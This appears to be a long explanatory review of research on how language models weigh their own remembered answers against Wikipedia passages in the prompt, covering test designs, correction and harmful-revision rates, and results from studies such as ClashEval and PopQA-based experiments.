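# Do language models keep or revise their own answers when shown Wikipedia text?

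## What is the two-stage test, and how are its results counted?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by predicting the text that follows. The answer can come from the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or from the prompt, which is the text the model receives along with the question. Researchers call the facts held in the weights *parametric knowledge*, and an answer that rests on the weights alone is a *parametric answer*. If the prompt includes an encyclopedia page, the model can take the answer from it.

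In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks passages that seem relevant from a collection of documents and puts them in the prompt with the question. Developers use it because a model's weights go out of date and store rare facts poorly, and retraining is expensive. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) lists RAG among the common remedies for these problems, but adds that researchers still poorly understand when a model uses or ignores the text it receives.

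A *knowledge conflict* occurs when a passage disagrees with the answer a model gives from its weights, called the parametric answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The parametric answer was malaria, but the passage correctly reported cholera. Passages can also mislead, because a search can return a page about the wrong person and a page can contain a mistake. Since neither the passage nor the model's memory is always right, a model should change its answer when that answer is wrong and keep it when it is right.

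Many of the experiments take their passages from Wikipedia, partly because its sister project, Wikidata, stores facts as triples of subject, relationship and object, such as a concerto, "composer" and a person. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, by taking triples of 16 relationship types from Wikidata and putting each subject into a hand-written question template. They also recorded the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, as a rough measure of how often people write about it. A version of GPT-3 correctly answered about 35% of all the questions from memory but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. Wikidata and Wikipedia thus supply the question, an estimate of whether the model will know the answer, and a passage that should contain it. Models are also commonly trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer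 from memory is often a failure to recall a page that the model has already processed.

### Reconsidering with and without a source

Researchers use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for asking a model to check its own answer without giving it any new information. This is unreliable for factual questions because the model can check the answer only against the same weights that produced it. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that intrinsic self-correction made models waver even on simple factual questions. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tried a second pass on a set of yes/no reading questions, and accuracy fell in 20 of 28 model settings.

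Intrinsic self-correction works better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, saw large gains on logic problems where a model can test a proposed solution clause by clause, and at most 2.1% of all answers there went from right to wrong. A model can't test a composer's name that way, but it can check the name against a source passage. The passage can contain a fact that the model's weights lack, so the evidence may justify changing the answer.

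### One exchange, step by step

The two-stage test examines that change within a single conversation. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The user asks who composed Violin Concerto No. 1, without supplying a source. The model gives its parametric answer, Pyotr Ilyich Tchaikovsky, which is wrong according to the answer key. The user then sends a "reference note" that describes Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor as one of the most popular works of its kind. The prompt now contains the question, the model's first answer and the note, and the model replies "Max Bruch". A change from a wrong answer to a right one is called a *correction*.

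A model M receives a question x and gives a first answer y₀ = M(x). It then receives a further message f and gives a final answer y₁ = M(x, y₀, f). Including y₀ in the second input defines the two-stage test, because the model then reads the passage with its own earlier answer in view. In this example, the user never disputes the first answer and the note never mentions Tchaikovsky, so the only sign of a conflict is that the two names differ.

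For PopQA questions, Ma and colleagues use the lead paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia page as the note. They count corrections only among questions the model first got wrong. For questions it first got right, they instead send a challenge that asks whether the model is sure but offers no evidence. Such a challenge is *pressure*, and it is disputed whether yielding to it resembles yielding to a passage. Their two headline rates therefore come from different questions and different messages, and neither covers cases where the model first answers correctly and is then shown a false passage.

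The Bruch question is also ambiguous, as template questions often are. Many composers wrote a first violin concerto, including Shostakovich and Paganini, and the question does not specify which one it is about. The note clarifies this as well as giving the answer, so a switch to "Max Bruch" may be partly due to the clearer question and not only to what the model learned from the note.

### Separate calls, and prompts that only report an earlier answer

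Much of the older work used a *separate-call test*, in which the experimenter asks the question in one session, then asks it again in a fresh session with the passage in the prompt. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, write r(q) for the response to the question alone and r(q|c) for the response with context c. The second expression doesn't include the earlier answer, and the model can't see that answer, so any resistance to the passage has to come from its weights.

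Kortukov and colleagues' separate-call test has three stages. They first collected parametric answers. They then discarded answers that were correct or that the passage did not contradict, using a second model to judge whether the passage implied the answer. Finally, they asked the remaining questions again with the passage and sorted the replies into correct updates, retained answers and incorrect updates, where the model changed its answer but was still wrong.

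The two-stage test doesn't require a live conversation. A language model carries nothing from one call to the next except the text in the prompt, so its "first turn" is text in the part of the transcript reserved for the model's own words. An experimenter can store an answer and replay it there. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this with 450 PopQA questions and five models. After the replayed answer, a user message announced that a new source disagreed, and then a one-sentence passage and the question again followed. In the Bruch exchange, the user didn't mention the conflict.

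Jeripity Venkata also tried a simpler imitation of the two-stage test, a single prompt containing "You said X", the passage and the question. Here the earlier answer appears in the user's message, and the transcript has no turn from the model. The model may therefore treat the sentence as another claim by the user. The results differed enough from those of the two-stage test for Jeripity Venkata to warn that researchers who use such prompts may effectively be running a test with no earlier answer. Researchers can estimate the effect of having answered first by running the separate-call and two-stage versions on the same questions with the same passages and measuring the difference between the results.

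### The possible outcomes

In every design, each question falls into one of four situations, depending on whether the model's first answer was right and whether the passage supports the right answer.

| | Passage supports the right answer | Passage supports a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | No conflict. Keeping it: confirmed answer. Changing it: harmful revision that no source called for. | Conflict. Keeping it: justified retention. Taking the passage's answer: harmful revision. |
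| **First answer wrong** | Conflict. Keeping it: retained error. Taking the passage's answer: correction. | Conflict, unless both contain the same mistake. Keeping it: retained error. Taking the passage's answer: exchanged error. |

A *harmful revision* is any change from a right answer to a wrong one, including a change to an answer that appears in neither the passage nor the first reply. *Retention* means that the final answer is the same as the first, whether that answer is right or wrong.

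The bottom right-hand cell, where the model's answer and the passage are both wrong, can be larger than expected. Every passage in Jeripity Venkata's experiment was false, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 52% of the questions correctly from memory, so for nearly half of them, keeping the answer and following the passage both led to an error. Those trials show which source the model favours, but not whether it chose well. The top left-hand cell, where both are right, deserves more attention outside experiments than it gets, because Augenstein reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text retrieved by real searches.

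### The rates and their denominators

Four rates summarise the table. An arrow marks the change from first to final answer.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Retention rate | final answer same as first ÷ all questions |
| Correction rate (C) | wrong→right ÷ (wrong→right + wrong→wrong) |
| Harmful revision rate (H) | right→wrong ÷ (right→wrong + right→right) |
| Follow rate | final answer is the passage's ÷ all conflict cases |

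The correction rate is calculated over all questions the model first answered wrongly, and the harmful revision rate over all those it first answered correctly. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) use "follow rate" for the share of replies that match a user's assertion. In a passage test, it is the share that match the passage.

If A is the share of first answers that were right, the final accuracy follows from an identity that Zhang sets out:

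final accuracy = A + (1 − A) × C − A × H

A model that answers most questions correctly at first has few wrong answers to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones. For such a model, even a low harmful revision rate can cancel out a high correction rate.

Mallen and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers with and without one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, in separate calls. GPT-3 was right both times on 24% of questions and wrong both times on 49%. Retrieval changed 17% from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 34% to 41%, even though the harmful revision rate (10 ÷ 34, or 29%) was higher than the correction rate (17 ÷ 66, or 26%), because there were more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. Search quality also mattered a good deal. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected questions and 14%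 of the spoiled ones.

The harmful revision rate depends heavily on its denominator, the number of answers a model got right at first, as Zhang's results on 1,319 arithmetic problems show. After a second pass without any source, Llama-3.1-8B and a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had each turned 44 right answers into wrong ones. Llama's rate was 19.1% because it had started with only 230 right answers, while the DeepSeek model had started with 1,049 and had a rate of 4.2%.

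Published rates do not always use the denominator that their definition implies. Wu and colleagues define *context bias* as the share of wrong final answers among questions where the first answer was right and the passage wrong. This is the harmful revision rate on false passages. In their table, Claude Opus, a 2024 model, takes the passage's answer in 31.3% of these cases and gives a third answer in 10.2%, a total of 41.5%. But in the text they report its context bias as 15.7%, which is half of 31.3% and looks like an average over both kinds of conflict, including cases where the passage was right. This figure may therefore not be comparable with another study's harmful revision rate.

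### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows what final accuracy leaves out. Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 100 questions from memory, get the same 60 right, and then read the same passages. The passages support the right answer for 60 questions, 36 that the models got right and 24 that they got wrong. When a model's first answer and the passage are both wrong, their answers differ. Model A takes the passage's answer in a quarter of the conflicts, and Model B does so in seven eighths of them.

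| Situation | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right, passage right | 36 | 36 kept | 36 kept |
| First right, passage wrong | 24 | 18 kept, 6 harmful revisions | 3 kept, 21 harmful revisions |
| First wrong, passage right | 24 | 18 kept, 6 corrections | 3 kept, 21 corrections |
| First wrong, passage wrong | 16 | 12 kept, 4 exchanged errors | 2 kept, 14 exchanged errors |
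| **Right at the end** | **100** | **36 + 18 + 6 = 60** | **36 + 3 + 21 = 60** |

Both models start and finish with 60% of their answers right. The retention rate is 84% for Model A and 44% for Model B. A corrects 6 of its 40 wrong answers (15%) and makes 6 of its 60 right answers wrong (10%). B corrects 21 of its 40 wrong answers (52.5%) and makes 21 of its 60 right answers wrong (35%). Of the 64 conflicts, A follows the passage in 16, a follow rate of 25%, and B in 56, a follow rate of 87.5%. Each model follows true and false passages at the same rate. B would therefore suit someone with a well-kept collection of documents, while A would suit someone whose search often returns bad ones.

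Only 24 of the 40 wrong answers in this example came with a passage that could help, so even a model that copied every passage would correct only 60% of them. It is therefore better to report the correction rate separately for each cell. On true passages alone, B's correction rate is 21 ÷ 24, or 87.5%.

### Where the counting goes wrong

With only its false passages, the invented test would have 40 questions, and Model A would beat Model B by 18 (45%) to 3 (7.5%). Wu and colleagues point out that a model can do well on this kind of test by ignoring the prompt. With only the true passages, there would be 60 questions, and B would beat A by 57 (95%) to 42 (70%), so the ranking depends on which passages are used. Ma and colleagues showed models true notes, and the models gave up wrong answers in 40 to 65% of cases on average. Kortukov and colleagues also used true documents. On tests like these,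 a model that believed everything it read would score best. A test therefore needs both true and false passages, and even then a pooled rate of change depends on the mix of questions. Gupta and colleagues advise authors to report the two directions of change separately.

A right first answer may also be a lucky guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models often guess a person's nationality from the name, or answer a question about colour with "red" because red is the most common answer. If a model drops such a guess after reading a false passage, the test counts a harmful revision even though the model had no knowledge to give up. For multiple-choice questions, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only those that the model still answers correctly after the options swap places. Open questions have no options to swap, but an experimenter can ask each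 one several times and check whether the answer stays the same, though some doubt remains even if it does. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) drew 21 answers to each of their moral-judgement questions, and note that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a model that would give the other answer up to 13% of the time (0.87^21 ≈ 0.05).

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the passage. Models usually pick each next word with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. In *MemStrata* (2026), a rerun of 500 identical requests produced 33 replies with different text, but only three of them changed between right and wrong. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, which reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that the remaining variation falls on the few questions where two answers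 are almost equally likely, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) places it at word probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. A passage is also likely to have the most effect on these questions.

Testing at temperature zero can hide answer changes. As Gupta and colleagues explain, a model that changes its answer in 20% of draws will still keep it in its single most likely reply, so the test will record a rate of zero. They drew 20 replies per question instead. Repeated draws also need a baseline. Huang and Zhang get one by replaying each transcript with the user's challenge deleted and everything else unchanged. The effect of the challenge is the rate of change with the challenge minus the rate without it. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without a challenge. A passage test needs the same control, a second turn that repeats the question without the passage.

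The form of the reply also affects the count. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* that, over repeated rounds of self-correction without a source, free-text answers changed far more often than multiple-choice answers to the same questions. Free text is also harder to score. Mallen and colleagues counted a reply as right if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, so "either Tchaikovsky or Bruch" would count as right. Jeripity Venkata searched for matching words of at least six letters, which risks missing short surnames such as "Bruch".

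Hedged replies and refusals should be counted separately, because they neither keep the first answer nor adopt the passage's. In Jeripity Venkata's two-stage condition, they made up 25.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other four models. A study that drops them therefore bases its follow rate on about three quarters of DeepSeek's replies but nearly all of the other models'. Jeripity Venkata checked the main result by counting these replies once as retention and once as following, a simple check that other studies could copy.

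Better scoring is possible. Kortukov and colleagues replaced exact matching with a model trained to classify whether two answers mean the same thing. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to grade free-text replies, then tested it on 48 replies that four annotators had labelled without seeing its grades. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 between the model and the annotators' majority label and averaged 0.63 among the annotators themselves.

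## How often do models follow a contradicting passage when they have not answered first?

In separate-call tests, the model can't see its earlier answer, so the rate at which it follows a contradicting passage is the baseline for measuring the effect of answering first. Published baselines range from under half of conflict cases to nearly all of them, and frontier models of 2026 have reached 97 to 99%. Much of this variation comes from how the experimenters made their passages, and some from how developers trained the models.

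### Swapped names

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for later tests. Each question came with a passage that contained the answer. When the answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, a program replaced every mention of it in the passage with another item of the same type. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, for example, "Taiwan" replaced "Germany". The researchers tested T5, an early language model, after training it further on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia.

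This test never asked for an answer without a passage. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, and counted a return to that answer after the swap as recall from memory. The model returned to it in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, did so in up to 75%. To summarise such results they used the *memorization ratio*:

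memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + passage's answers)

The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, which can be numerous. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) quotes Longpre's Natural Questions result as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes. That gives a ratio of 27%, but the other 36% of replies matched neither answer. Some of these came from neither memory nor the passage. For example, when a question asked what "El Pollo Loco" means and the altered passage gave "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

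On Natural Questions, T5 gave the passage's answer more than twice as often as the original one. Later papers nonetheless often cite this work as evidence that models favour memorised answers, and Wu and colleagues summarise it as a "strong preference" for training data. T5 kept the original answer mostly on test questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, where the ratio was 27.1%, compared with 1.5% on the other questions. The lower figure may only mean that the model never knew the original answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) warns that this may be true whenever the ratio is low.

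Training also explains part of the retention. Chen and colleagues repeated the swap test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that can read many passages at once. When they trained it with one passage per question, that passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time, and the memorization ratio was 14.1%. With 100 passages, at least one contained the answer 88.7% of the time, and the ratio fell to 3.6%. A version trained on 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of 1.5%, so the number of passages in the test did not cause the drop. A model probably learns to answer from its weights when the passages it trains on often lack the answer. Longpre and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained T5 on less relevant passages.

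### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps themselves made models look stubborn. Changing "Washington D.C." to "London" in one of their passages produced a sentence saying London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., as a careful human reader might well have done. Longpre and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem. People who graded their passages judged 84% of the swapped ones fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

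Xie and colleagues asked eight models questions from PopQA and had each model write background information supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support it. For the capital of the Kingdom of France, the passage named Néma and mentioned a government website that listed it. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, so the remaining answers were fairly firm. Finally, the models chose between their own answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain".

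The models, especially the three commercial ones, often kept their answers when the passages had swapped names, but rarely when the passages were fluent. When given only two contrary passages, GPT-4 had a memorization ratio of 8.9% and ChatGPT had one of 3.7%. The same models received both the swapped and fluent passages with the same type of question, so this comparison is the best evidence that passage quality accounts for much of the early disagreement.

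The models kept their own answer more often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting it. GPT-4 kept its answer in 65.4% of cases with one passage on each side, and in 50.3% with two contrary passages and one supporting passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The model had written the supporting passage itself as background when it first answered, although the prompt presented it as evidence, so the result may partly reflect a preference for its own writing.

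The bias also does not appear in every model. ChatGPT kept its own answer in only 43.0% of the evenly balanced cases, where a model with no preference would keep it half the time. For some models, the order of the passages made more difference than their content. Llama2-7B kept its answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's results hardly changed with the order, so they are the strongest evidence of a real bias.

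### What makes a passage persuasive

The fluent passages also contained invented evidence, such as the government website, so coherence may not be the only reason models followed them. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested some of the possible causes separately in 31 models with downloadable weights. Their basic prompt was a false statement followed by a question: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Replacing the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or word fragments) raised the share of answers taken from the prompt in every model. The median rise was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

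Simpler changes sometimes had as much effect. In the Pythia models, a family built for research, stating the false capital twice raised the share to between 85 and 97%. Fouilhé and colleagues also put an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question. This raised the share from 29% to 93% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, but in other families it often lowered the share, by 38.8 points in one Ministral model. Only the passage that elaborated on the false claim had a consistent effect across families. This suggests that its content matters as well as its length, though repetition may account for part of the gain.

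### True and false passages in one test

Longpre's altered passages were all false. Xie's contrary passages could be true, since a model's own answer was sometimes wrong, but the main rates combine results for true and false passages. Wu and colleagues designed ClashEval to separate the two cases.

The 1,294 questions in Wu and colleagues' study cover drug dosages, news, Olympic records, years, personal names and places. The last four groups come from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a page, so the unaltered page contained the answer. The researchers then changed the answer on the page. They multiplied dosages, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They replaced names and places with similar, fictitious or comical ones, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

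ClashEval is a separate-call test, and the table covers the questions on which exactly one of the two sources, memory or page, was right.

| Model | Memory right, passage wrong: kept own answer | Memory right, passage wrong: took passage's answer | Memory right, passage wrong: gave a third answer | Memory wrong, passage right: took passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
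| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus took the answer from a right passage equally often, in about 90% of cases, but GPT-4o took it from a wrong passage almost twice as often. If Opus had simply discounted whatever was in the prompt, it would also have taken the answer from right passages less often. Third answers, which match neither the passage nor the model's memorized answer, need their own column because the memorization ratio leaves them out. Llama-3's ratio on wrong passages would be 28%, which seems to imply that it followed 72% of them, but it followed only 53%.

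The gap between the columns probably overstates how well these models detect ordinary mistakes. Only the false passages included absurd values, such as a tenfold dose, which are easy to reject. The two kinds of conflict also involve different questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 62.8% of the questions about Olympic records from memory but only 8.8% of those about recent news, so the news questions mostly fall among the cases in which memory was wrong. Wu and colleagues say their collection contains far more errors than real searches would return, so the rates don't estimate how often deployed systems go wrong.

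Most RAG systems supply several passages, and the extra text can make a model less likely to follow a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each prompt, GPT-4o's follow rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3% on wrong passages, but only from 90.3% to 86.8% on right ones. Claude Opus benefited less, as its follow rate fell by 5 points on wrong passages and 12 on right ones.

### Confidence and implausibility

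In ClashEval, models took the page's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their parametric answer, the one they gave without the page. This probability was one of two measurements that helped predict which answer a model would give. Wu and colleagues calculated it by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to each token of its parametric answer. The slope relating this probability to the follow rate ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across models and subjects. At the steepest slope, a 10-point rise in the probability went with a 4.5-point fall in the follow rate.

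This would be desirable if token probability accurately measured how reliable a model's memory is, but it is only a rough guide. GPT-4o's average token probability was 0.85 on questions about names, yet it answered only 44.5% of them correctly from memory.

The model also accepted the value on the page less often the further it was from the reference answer. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the unaltered page and 45 mg, also wrong, from an altered one. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it kept its answer of 20 mg. Similarly, it accepted Sevastopol as the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". The 60.8% follow rate averages over all degrees of alteration, so the rate for small, believable errors is probably higher.

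Longpre and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in T5. When they replaced a date or number in the passage with a name or place, the model gave its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. These swaps make the sentence ungrammatical as well as false, so the result doesn't separate the effect of implausibility from that of poor fluency. ClashEval's altered numbers separate the two better, because a sentence reads as well with 300 mg as with 30 mg.

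Wu and colleagues also tested whether token probabilities could improve the choice. Their rule compared the probability of the model's answer without the page to that of its answer with the page. Raw probabilities were on different scales, because models assign very high probabilities to answers they can copy from the prompt. It worked better to rank each answer's probability among those of other answers produced the same way, with or without the page, and keep the answer from memory if it ranked higher. With this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept a wrong answer despite a correct passage in 8.5% of all conflicts, up from 2.1%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which source was right that was not reflected in the model's ordinary answers.

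### Size, familiarity and the wording of the question

Larger models tend to recall more facts, so they more often have a remembered answer that conflicts with a false statement. Longpre and colleagues found that, on questions similar to the training data, the memorization ratio rose from below 15% in a T5 model with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency across their 31 models, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers. That share also varied by subject, averaging 58% in cases about a country's official language but only 7% in those about a company's headquarters.

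Some of the low shares reflect missing knowledge, as with Longpre's unfamiliar questions. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement. A high follow rate for such a model does not measure how readily it would give up an answer.

How often a fact's subject appears in ordinary text is a weaker predictor of whether a model follows the passage than earlier work implied. For frequently mentioned countries, 17 of the 31 models gave the remembered capital instead of the passage's clearly more often. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, though their word counts may also differ from the frequencies in Qwen's undisclosed training data. Post-training, which turns a text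 predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of remembered answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

The form of the question could outweigh all of these factors. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used the "Q:" and "A:" format, but it gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country. The difference may be smaller in a normal conversation, because these tests used raw text without the usual chat formatting and allowed only ten tokens for an answer. Even so, a follow rate from a single question format is weak evidence about a model in general. Follow rates also vary with instructions about which source to trust.

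### Planted answers and small models

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights in a setting closer to everyday retrieval. Each prompt contained five passages. One was a Wikipedia passage in which a program had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and the other four did not contain the answer. The models could decline to answer. Of the 2,350 answers collected under several sets of instructions, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right.

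The last figure is weak evidence that passages almost always override what models remember, because the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. The prompts also told them to use only the passages. The percentages leave out refusals, which made up about 71% of all replies to the misleading prompts. The percentages therefore describe only what small models write when they do answer, and can't be compared directly with ClashEval's rates for questions that a model first got right.

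The models were evidently far better at recognising that an answer was missing than that it was false. When an instruction allowed them to decline, they answered at most 1% of the time if none of the passages contained an answer, but 41.6% of the time on average if the planted answer was present. They repeated planted answers less often on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages, than on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that swapping the answer in a HotpotQA passage often breaks the link between the facts and makes the passage look wrong. If so, the lower rate is another effect of plausibility.

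### Passages that contradict nothing

A passage can also override a model's knowledge without offering a different answer. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a test called EchoQA from facts that each model had already recalled correctly, described in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They added text that contradicted the fact, was unrelated to it, or supplied only half of what the question required. The multiple-choice questions included "unknown" as an option, and the prompt told the model to combine the text with its own knowledge.

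When given irrelevant text about other people or things, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50.4% of the PopQA-based questions, even though it had shown that it knew the facts behind all of them. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did so for only 6.1%. Xie and colleagues had found a similar effect in ChatGPT, which gave its original answer in only 9.8% of cases after reading a single irrelevant passage. When GPT-4o was told more forcefully to use its own knowledge, its "unknown" replies fell below 1%, so it could still recall the facts and had apparently treated the passage as the limit of what it should use.

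This is clearer with the half-complete texts, which supply only some of the facts needed to answer. If a passage says that a fictional person was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of that person's birthplace, the model has to add that the Earth is round. On biology questions of this kind, Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" in 23.9% of cases without any text and in 62.7% with a half-complete text. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which this model answered correctly without the text but not with it. In 93.5% of them, it had relied on the text and the answer options, sometimes stating that it lacked enough information. They suspect that post-training is responsible, because its examples seldom require the model to combine the text with what it remembers.

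Memory can also affect how well a model reads a document, even if the model never states the remembered fact. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made fictitious versions by inventing names and changing numbers and dates, but kept the structure of the text and the reasoning the same. All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points (7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6).

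Only 1.0 to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions matched the original fact, so reciting facts about the real topic explains few of the models' mistakes. Familiarity therefore seems to help them follow a text in some way beyond supplying the answer.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested documents in which they replaced only some of the details. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the document became wholly fictitious. They attribute the dip to knowledge conflict, because a half-altered document attaches false details to names the model still recognises, while a fully invented one contradicts little that the model has learned. Mixed documents may also be harder to read, like Xie's sentence about London and the Washington Monument.

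## Does answering first make a model keep its answer?

Answering first usually makes a model more likely to keep its answer, but the size of the effect varies. It hardly changes how often some models follow the passage, while in one model that rate fell by more than 40 percentage points. The most direct measurement used passages of a single invented sentence. In tests with longer, real documents, the effect was large in one model and small in others. No study has yet isolated the effect with real Wikipedia articles.

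### One false sentence in three prompts

In the test of five models and 450 PopQA questions described earlier, Jeripity Venkata put the same false sentence about each question into three prompts. A program wrote each sentence by replacing the right answer with a random one of the same type. For the question "Who directed *Supercock*?", whose right answer is Gus Trikonis, it produced "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." Two of the prompts also included the model's stored reply to the question alone.

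| Condition | What the model read |
|---|---|
| No first answer | The false sentence, then the question |
| Reported first answer | A single user message with the words "You said", the stored reply, the word "Now", the false sentence and the question |
| Real first turn | The question, then the stored reply in the model's own turn, then a user message with "New source disagrees.", the false sentence and the question again |

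The next table gives the follow rates.

| Model | No first answer | Reported first answer | Real first turn | Change from no first answer to real first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | −14.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | −14.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | −1.6 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | −12.2 points |
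| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | −42.6 points |

Each rate is based on about 450 questions, so the margin of error on Claude's 85.1% is roughly 3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 14-point fall, but it could explain Gemini's fall of 1.6 points. Gemini can resist false sentences, since it followed only 11.8% of them when prompted to use its own knowledge, but answering first was not enough to make it do so.

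DeepSeek's fall is only partly due to its keeping its own answer more often. After a real first turn, 25.5% of its replies matched neither answer, which leaves about 21% in which it kept its own. With no first answer, it gave its own answer in at most 4% of replies. That is a rise of at least 17 points, and hedged replies and refusals account for much of the rest of the fall.

Even after answering in a real first turn, all five models gave up their answer more often than they kept it. Claude and GPT-5.5 still adopted about five in six false claims, each from an unnamed source that gave no evidence.

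### Famous and obscure subjects

The effect was much larger for well-known subjects. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each cell below gives the follow rate with no first answer, then the rate after a real first turn.

| Model | Obscure (27–373 views) | Middle (379–2,864 views) | Famous (2,893–492,490 views) |
|---|---|---|---|
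| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% → 95.3% | 98.7% → 88.0% | 98.7% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 94.6% | 97.3% → 86.0% | 98.7% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 96.0% | 98.7% → 97.3% | 97.3% → 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 84.6% | 87.3% → 78.7% | 72.0% → 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 64.4% | 96.7% → 52.0% | 94.0% → 43.4% |

Without a first answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the Wikipedia sentence almost equally often for famous and obscure subjects. After a real first turn, their follow rates fell by about 5 points for obscure subjects and 27 points for famous ones. Llama was 23 points less likely to follow the sentence for famous subjects than for obscure ones even without a first turn, and a first turn widened that gap to only 31 points, so most of the gap has some cause other than answering first.

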